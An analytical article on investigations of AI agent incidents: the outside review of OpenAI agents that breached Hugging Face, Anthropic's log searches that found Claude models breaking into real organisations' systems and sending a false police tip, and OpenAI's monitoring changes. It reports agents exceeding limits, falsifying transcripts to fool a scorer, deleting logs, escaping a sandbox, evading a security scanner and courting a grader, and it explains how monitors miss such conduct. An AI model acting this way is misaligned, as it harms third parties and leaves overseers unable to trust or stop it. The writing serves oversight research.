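In late July 2026, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research into its offices to study the records of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts, so the three outside researchers could try to work out weeks later what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their results and explains at length how far readers should trust them.

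### The terms

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 in API credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises. After the researchers reported gaps in their data, it invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days between July 29 and August 16. They could study the logs only at OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not search the company's systems, so they had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the deactivated research model behind most of the attack.

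The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13, which is close to the range the transcripts covered in practice, since virtually all of them dated from July 7 or later. The researchers saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on July 6. In it, an agent gained control of the server and found other agents already exchanging messages there.

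The researchers' inquiry was limited to seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted a broader inquiry and thought a thorough investigation should establish which safeguards were active. But the scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

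OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers' private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the report, and the researchers had to paraphrase others. In return, they could describe the terms of the investigation and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and they say it had not.

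### Getting the right transcripts

On the first visit, the researchers began with about 80 transcripts and later received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Such a search can miss agents that contributed in less obvious ways, for instance by assigning work to others.

The researchers used the message board to estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts. The board's entries came from Artifactory's storage, which was separate from the transcripts, so the researchers could pick messages at random and search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for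 agents the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule to choose transcripts. It supplied any ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that came from either of the two models involved and mentioned the board's location, 1,196 in total. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts. They drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more.

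Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support this, since finding 99 authors out of 100 is consistent with a true share as low as about 95%. They estimate that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Some transcripts ended early, and when an agent's container reset, the transcript lost its most recent entries. One agent found messages of its own on the board that it did not remember sending.

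The test cannot detect agents that never used this board. Agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services, although OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of their unauthorised communication on Artifactory was on the main board.

At first, the researchers thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. With the extra transcripts, they learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually a major coordinator. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others.

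Tracing messages between agents may become more important. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong forum's discussion of the report, worries that future agents could split up incriminating work so that no single transcript looks alarming. The commenter acknowledges that most transcripts in this incident contained obvious evidence of cheating.

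### How models read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average were 3 million, they would total about 3.9 billion tokens, far too many for three people to read. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading.

They swept the full dataset 12 times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or helping other agents. The model read each transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then examined the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, searched some transcripts further and wrote a summary.

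Speed mattered because the researchers had so little time on site. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens a minute and eventually raised the limit to 400 million. On the assumption above, 12 sweeps would take nearly 20 hours at the first rate and about two hours at the second.

The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. They gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest within the available time and computing budget. The researchers estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw a clock. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 100 steps later, 14:50, the software would place the 20th step at 14:10. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but estimates could be hours off where clock readings were sparse.

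The three researchers checked some results much more carefully than others. They read many messages and selected parts of transcripts, but their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers did not have time to read much of what several sweeps found. The result about the attacking agents' motives was one of the less thoroughly checked. A model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about ExploitGym's automated scorer, or access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution or other agents' transcripts; many agents were in both groups. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, but they did not inspect these labels in detail.

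### What the main counts mean

The investigation produced three widely quoted numbers, each with a different denominator:

| Count | Denominator | How the researchers obtained it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents took part in the message board | At least tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments | Transcripts that mentioned the board's location | Leaves out agents that used only other channels |
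| More than 70,000 messages and files | 1.2 million entries on the main board | Software that sorted entries by their format and reassembled files | About 82,000 entries remained unsorted |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | The roughly 1,200 agents on the board | A sweep by GPT-5.6 Sol | Includes preparation, such as looking for exposed credentials |

OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents in the experiments. If there were 20,000, about 6% took part in the board. That share is weak evidence of how the rest would have behaved, because many may never have come across the board.

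The message count depends on what counts as a message, because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, which made up 87% of the entries. Counting every entry would have given a total about 17 times as high. Even with the files reassembled, the report's tables give either about 63,000 or about 70,000 ordinary messages for almost the same period, plus 5,161 files. "Over 70,000" is therefore a reasonable rounded figure.

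About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. The second figure better reflects how agents responded when they had the opportunity, because the first includes agents that had stopped running by then or had not yet started. Both figures may include agents that took part only briefly.

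### Reviewers that believed the agents

Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that the AI analysis of the transcripts was "very credulous".

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The model reviewing the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another reviewer to look at the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the agent had got approval from the other agents on the board.

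The reviewer's gullibility could not have changed the message count, because software counted the messages by their format, but it could have distorted conclusions about the agents' intentions. The search for attempts to deceive people found only rare and fairly weak examples. Agents may have seldom tried, or the reviewer may have accepted their excuses. Wijk and colleagues warn that the bias could also have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

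The finding that no agent alerted a person is probably more reliable, because any warning sent should appear in the transcript. A sweep found only three to six agents that had considered sending one. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed instead of alerting a person.

To reduce these errors, the researchers adjusted their prompts, checked samples by hand and had doubtful cases reviewed again. This helped only partly, and they still had to rely heavily on the models' judgement. They caught one reviewer leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and they expect that other errors remain. They did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misleading them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

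Commenters on LessWrong asked whether the team could have used Anthropic's Claude or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A model from another developer might not have had the same bias as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI would have had to either let a competitor's service process its confidential transcripts or run the open-weight model on its own machines.

Three people could not have investigated an incident of this size in six days without AI models to review the transcripts. The models were useful for finding passages worth reading but much less dependable at judging them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that the idea of countering rogue AI with more AI "came up short" in this case, which is fair as a judgement on the models' reliability.

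### Whether the agents falsified the evidence

The agents had a reason to tamper with their own transcripts. They concluded from the ExploitGym research paper that the scorer would read each transcript and reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for this. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

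Some of them succeeded on a small scale. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a false record of a tool call, the step in which an agent runs a command and receives its output. These records show either output that the command did not produce or a command that the agent did not run. All the cases the researchers found were obvious tests.

Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, their stated aim was to mislead the automated scorer rather than a person, although Axios describes them as trying to "cover their tracks". The intended target matters for judging their motives, but a falsified transcript would mislead a human investigator just as well.

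The true number is probably higher than 96, because the sweep missed some cases that the researchers knew about from other work. An earlier sweep for deception had not detected the tampering, which the researchers discovered only on their third visit. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published without knowing that some of their evidence was false.

Detection was easier because the agents did not try to disguise their chains of thought, where they often wrote down what they were testing, and because their preparations remained visible in the transcripts. The researchers looked for subtler tampering and found none. They acknowledge that fully successful tampering might leave no trace, but they would then expect to see some attempts of intermediate sophistication, and they saw only simple tests.

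Agents also often edited log files they could reach to remove evidence after the fact. This did not affect the transcripts the researchers read, because OpenAI recorded those through a different mechanism. The researchers found no case up to July 13 of an agent successfully changing an earlier transcript entry. After that date, agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems, and the researchers could not rule out that some gained the ability to make such changes. They also could not rule out changes to the message board, because OpenAI did not copy its contents until July 20. They consider significant changes there unlikely, because every attempt they saw to delete a message failed.

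Records that the agents couldn't access can settle some of these doubts. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the transcripts show agents losing access that day. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the researchers' estimates matched them to within a few minutes. Comparing the suspicious tool calls with network or operating-system logs would be a stronger test, because those logs could show which commands actually ran.

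### Criticism of the scope and of OpenAI's control

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. The researchers could not examine that compromise because it continued after July 13.

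One commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that the researchers should have withdrawn, or at least protested publicly, when they learned that agents were already coordinating in June and that most records of this coordination would not be available to them. A reply, apparently from one of the researchers, pointed out that the root causes of the behaviour were out of scope. That is accurate but doesn't answer the objection. The report can explain how agents organised an attack after July 8, but not how they came to use message boards.

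Other critics focused on OpenAI's power over the researchers. One said the report should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it, stop providing free credits and decide whether to invite METR again. Wijk and colleagues partly accept this. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Despite working with OpenAI, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

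OpenAI's handling of the transcripts is mixed evidence on whether it deliberately supplied uninformative documents, as some readers suspected. In early August, the researchers offered to continue with an incomplete set if they could describe its limits. OpenAI accepted, saying that a complete set would take substantial additional time. It then confirmed on a larger sample that most of the activity was missing and handed over nearly 1,200 transcripts, which a company interested only in limiting the damage would have had little reason to do.

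OpenAI may have had legitimate secrets to protect, such as how it trained the research model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, told The Indian Express that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. The spokesperson's statement did not commit OpenAI to a wider scope next time. Platformer notes that the company did not have to make this much public.

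## Anthropic's searches of its past evaluation logs

Unlike METR and Redwood Research, which were investigating a known attack, Anthropic began searching its records without knowing whether there was anything to find. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic started checking old cybersecurity evaluations for signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been offline. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Later searches turned up a fourth break-in and a range of less serious cases, including a false tip to the police.

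### What the figure of 141,006 counts

The number most often quoted from this search is the number of evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed because Claude could have obtained internet access in them. It comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), posted on July 30. Each run was a single test session (Fortune, 2026). The total is much larger than the number of runs known to have caused harm. Six runs led to a break-in, and four of those attacked the same organisation.

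Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how often Claude misbehaves. BTW Media points out that the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date. A model in a properly sealed environment also can't attack a real company, however badly it behaves. The number of runs with a live connection would be a better denominator, but the July post does not give it.

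### Four break-ins

All the break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must enter a fictional target's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests, supplied the environments. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do.

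| What happened | Model | Date | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | July 24 |
| Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's systems | Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | July 24 |
| Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Internal research model | April 2026 or later | July 24 |
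| Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August |

In its July post, Anthropic dated the earliest of the first three incidents to April but did not date each one, so the longest that any of them went unnoticed was between 12 and 16 weeks. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months.

Anthropic found all four incidents in transcripts. None of the organisations in the first three had detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package, did automatically remove the package after about an hour. This limited the damage, but apparently nobody traced the package to Anthropic until the company told PyPI about it.

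### Why nobody noticed

Anthropic already had the logs, but its staff wrongly believed the test environments were offline. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, while a misconfiguration left the machines connected. Staff therefore had little reason to look for outgoing traffic, and they might have mistaken a real company's name in a transcript for a realistic detail of the exercise.

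A test of the outgoing connection before each evaluation would have exposed the mistaken belief, and Anthropic now asks its partners to run one. Storing more logs would have been the remedy if nobody had recorded the runs, but transcripts and network logs existed, and the company acknowledges that it or Irregular could have found the problem by reviewing them more thoroughly.

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, which was a clear warning sign. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint's failure to abort its task could also have triggered an alert, much as OpenAI's engineers could have learned from the agents' notes about missing files that their tasks were broken.

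Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can show how common a frequent behaviour is, but it is a poor way to catch a rare one. If Anthropic had sampled 5% of runs at random, a break-in confined to one run would have had a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the chance of including at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs would have been only 19%.

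### The transcripts that the first search missed

Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search its records so that it could publish quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found more transcripts from environments with internet access that the agents had missed. These included the January break-in, so the July count of three was too low even for the category it was meant to cover.

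Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included reinforcement learning environments, logs of agents working for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's September 9 assessment, the scan first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

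Finding all four incidents is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the scan would catch others. A scan that detected only half of incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like, which may have influenced how it set up the search.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought for sabotage and extreme recklessness, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place. METR and Redwood Research had found GPT-5.6 Sol similarly credulous when it reviewed OpenAI's agents. The scan of 481 million transcripts did identify the Mythos 5 incident, perhaps because evidence of a real connection is harder to explain away than evidence of bad conduct. A reviewer that accepts a model's excuses could still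 miss a less obvious case.

### A second reading of the same transcripts

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents changed considerably between July and September. In its first post, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and said the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. It also expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

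By September, Anthropic thought it had made overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now attributed the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing what it could see, and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop the first time may have been chance. Opus 4.7 was more responsive and attacked much less often when researchers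 added clues that it had no authorisation.

In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September assessment adds that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic found the first three break-ins within two days of starting to look, but took about six more weeks to reach its present interpretation, and those weeks also count towards the detection delay. Publishing early meant that the first account was too favourable to the models, but it was the right decision because the affected organisations needed to know and other developers could check for the same fault.

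The chain of thought may also be a less reliable record than it seems. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid doing this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic did not say which models were affected.

### Pauses and reassigned staff

After finding the break-ins, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By August 31, both kinds of evaluation and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review.

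During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. In evaluations, it can block an action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. The company also ran monitors over recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of. None of these cases had led to a compromise of outside systems.

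Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers these pauses along with a large reassignment of staff. The reassignment was part of a security drive that began in early April, not a response to the incidents. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning for safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, before anyone knew about the break-ins. The drive also blocked outgoing traffic from Anthropic's own computing clusters by default, but that could not protect a test environment built by another company.

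The August post also describes a problem that staff caught in time. In February, during reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview, they saw the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They recognised this as an attempt to win over a grader, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false positives. In April, the company froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing the problems.

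### Misused websites and a false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic reported more cases from its continuing review. They were much less serious than the break-ins, but they involved ordinary websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to complete a calculation, and Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the required fee. An unreleased model submitted a real government form. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, submitted another after being told to stop before the final step.

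Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had been told to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The department received the tip on July 18, flagged it as spam and did not pass it on. Anthropic found the transcript on September 28, 72 days later. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

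Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* confirms that these cases also came to light through a review of transcripts, not a live alert. The false tip fell outside the first search, which covered only cyber evaluations. The September scan included many other evaluations, but Anthropic found the tip almost three weeks after publishing that scan's results. The scan may not have included this transcript, or its reviewer may have considered the tip too minor to report.

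Searching transcripts for signs of internet access is also much less useful when the model is supposed to have it. A public web address is a warning sign in a sealed cyber exercise, but nearly every transcript from a web browsing test contains one, so a reviewer has to judge what the model did on each page. Many public web-search benchmarks run on the live internet by default.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had previously done this only for cyber tests and some other high-risk ones. The cutoff will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch this behaviour. In staff tests, its new tools blocked every case in the report, but as with OpenAI's improved monitor, this is limited evidence that they would block new ones.

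The company also plans to move its internal agents to centralised, isolated infrastructure and check them more often with safety classifiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. This could help future reviews as well as live monitoring. At least one of the October cases arose when an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for work, so evaluation logs alone would not have revealed it. If all agents run on one platform, the company can apply the same logging and retention rules to all of them, and a search is less likely to miss a whole set of transcripts.

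### What a search of old records can establish

A retrospective review can prove that an event happened, particularly when someone else holds a matching record, as the Philadelphia police did. It is much weaker evidence that nothing else happened. The number of incidents it finds is a lower bound, which depends on several steps:

incidents found = all incidents × share with stored transcripts × share of those searched × share of those flagged × share of those recognised

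If there were 20 incidents and the four shares were 90%, 80%, 90% and 75%, the review would find about 10 of them, even though no single step performed badly.

Each step affected what Anthropic found. If the company had deleted transcripts after six months, the record of the January break-in would have been gone before anyone found it in August. The first search did not cover the relevant transcripts. The search terms determined which transcripts the September scan flagged. The chain-of-thought monitors showed that a reviewer can read the transcript of an incident without recognising it.

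Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts could rule out a common problem but not a handful of break-ins. About 472 million transcripts did not pass the September scan's first stage. If people read 10,000 of them and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, or about 140,000 transcripts with incidents.

Anthropic would learn more by hiding staged break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds. It could also start from separate records, such as a list of every outside address its evaluation machines contacted, and check whether the scan had identified the runs responsible. METR and Redwood Research used this approach when they traced messages from OpenAI's agents back to their authors.

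Anthropic discovered that contractors had held 133 million conversations with its models while filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company thought this was very unlikely to have raised the risk in practice, but said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

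The press has reported much larger counts of incidents. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in late September. That total, from unnamed sources, includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were deliberately trying to make models misbehave, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's four break-ins and doesn't show that the company's published reviews missed thousands of similar events.

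### Independent checks

Anthropic selected the transcripts, ran the scans and decided which cases were serious enough to publish. Outside evaluators could check those decisions, but they still depend largely on the developers for access. On September 9, the British MP Liam Byrne raised concerns about reports that Anthropic had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In mid-November, Kumari found in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still took place inside the companies, despite calls for independent assessment.

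Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR covering the four break-ins, and it is considerably broader than METR's agreement with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks initially, whereas METR had six days on OpenAI's premises. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR could therefore choose which transcripts to search, including some that Anthropic's scan had passed over.

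## OpenAI's live monitoring of agents in coding, evaluation and training

Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old transcripts, in one case at least six months later. Live monitoring is meant to shorten that delay by checking an agent's work while it runs or soon afterwards, so that someone can step in. OpenAI at first mainly monitored the agents that write code for its own staff. After the Hugging Face breach, it extended the monitors to reinforcement learning and evaluations.

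### Coding agents inside the company

OpenAI's monitors check an agent's chain of thought together with its tool calls for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage or attempts to bypass security. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites OpenAI as reporting that less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored and that the monitors outperformed employees at raising concerns.

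The 99.9% coverage figure applies only to coding transcripts. OpenAI's monitors could have had that coverage in July and still missed the breach, because they were not running on the cyber evaluations that led to it. The unmonitored 0.1% could also matter disproportionately if those sessions were exempt because they involved sensitive work.

Employees are a fairly weak baseline for judging the monitors. A researcher usually sees only their own sessions, may not read every step, and wants the task finished. If employees reported two out of ten incidents and the monitors found five, the monitors would do much better than employees but still miss half the incidents.

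OpenAI also checks some actions before they take effect. In Codex, its coding tool, an optional "auto-review" mode has a second model examine any tool call that needs elevated permissions. The reviewer then blocks the call or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests on a set of transcripts from the breach, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This result, like the company's claim about its current monitors, would be more informative with a false-alarm rate.

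Another preliminary test suggests that a model can behave differently in a coding session than in a bare evaluation. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that Codex normally gives a model, the model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall to less than 1% of the usual rate. So a developer that sees few alerts from its coding agents can't assume that the same model behaves well in its evaluations.

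### Reading the whole session

OpenAI's internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods showed the limits of checking one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes behaviour that the company's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and submitted the results there. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

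In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential. The model got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. It wrote in its chain of thought and in comments to the user that it was trying to avoid the scanner. A monitor that judged each command separately might have missed the evasion, but one that read the steps and the reasoning together would have had plain evidence of it.

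OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The user probably understands the task best, but also has the strongest reason to let it continue.

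OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved before. The company says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, without giving counts, and missed only low-severity cases. The model may not have misbehaved again in every rerun, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model had no good reason to explore other machines, but it did so and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI may have rated these cases low because they did little harm. Someone trying to predict the model's future behaviour would pay more attention to what it attempted than to the harm that resulted.

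OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. It published this claim on the day its investigators linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The two findings can both be true because the new monitor covered internal use of the model, and the breach came from evaluations.

### The expansion after the breach

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, describes a new multi-stage monitoring system. The first stage uses activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute to examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the full sequence of events.

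OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On August 7, after deciding that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. A capability threshold covers the models that could do the most damage, but weaker models can also cause trouble. The model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police was one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

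The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. An experiment whose agents need 1,000 accelerator-hours would need about 200 more for monitoring, although OpenAI says the proportion varies a lot between workloads. The first stage should need fairly little compute because it uses activity that the model has already computed, so the investigators probably use most of the monitoring compute.

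OpenAI's two accounts from August differ on what its monitors had covered before the breach. The August 18 post says the monitors focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's technical report, published later that month, says they focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". Training runs are research workloads, so the report implies thinner coverage of training. If the report is more accurate, it would help explain how agents could build a message board during training without triggering a response.

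Under its new response rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to either show that the alert is false or pause the activity.

A limit like this could have made a large difference on July 19. The alert came at 12:03, so it would have required responders to pause the agents by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43.

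But a notification that meets OpenAI's half-hour goal can also arrive too late. On July 11, agents were sharing working Hugging Face credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted data from the company's server. The half hour starts only when the monitors surface a concern, so the time they take to notice the behaviour adds to the delay. Preventing harm that happens this quickly requires a check that can block an action before it takes effect, like the one on Anthropic's main internal platform.

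OpenAI's August documents mix measures that were already in force with others that it was still building:

| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of training and evaluations with tools, for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level | Required |
| Monitoring of every workload that gives a model tools | Goal, with deployment under way |
| Notification within 30 minutes | Goal |
| Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts | In use |
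| Pause if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Expected of the teams paged |
| Automatic end to an evaluation if nobody answers a page | In development |
| Company-wide tool for halting evaluations by type of agent or task | In development |
| More sensors on individual machines, and tripwires for intruders | Partly deployed |
| Severity levels and named decision-makers for misaligned behaviour | In development |

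The measures already in use mostly helped OpenAI notice a problem and alert someone. Several of the unfinished measures were meant to stop the agents, which OpenAI had trouble doing a month later.

### How many alerts are real

Serious incidents are rare compared with the number of transcripts, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose agents produce one million transcripts a day, ten of which contain a real incident. The monitor has 90% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts:

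true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

With these invented numbers, only about one alert in 112 is real. The 90% figure for recall is reasonable, though. Charnock and colleagues report that when Anthropic tested its training monitor on known ways of cheating, it reliably detected around 90% of them. A monitor may do worse on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.

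If each alert took a person 30 minutes, reviewing them all would take about 505 hours of work a day, or 21 people on duty at all times. A duty to pause would also be very disruptive with this many alerts, because any false alarm that staff could not dismiss in time would stop someone's experiment.

A second stage can examine the flagged transcripts more closely before they reach a person. The table assumes that it keeps 90% of the true alerts:

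| Arrangement | Real incidents reaching staff | False alarms reaching staff | Share of alerts that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 505 hours |
| Second stage dismisses 99% of false alarms | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 9 hours |
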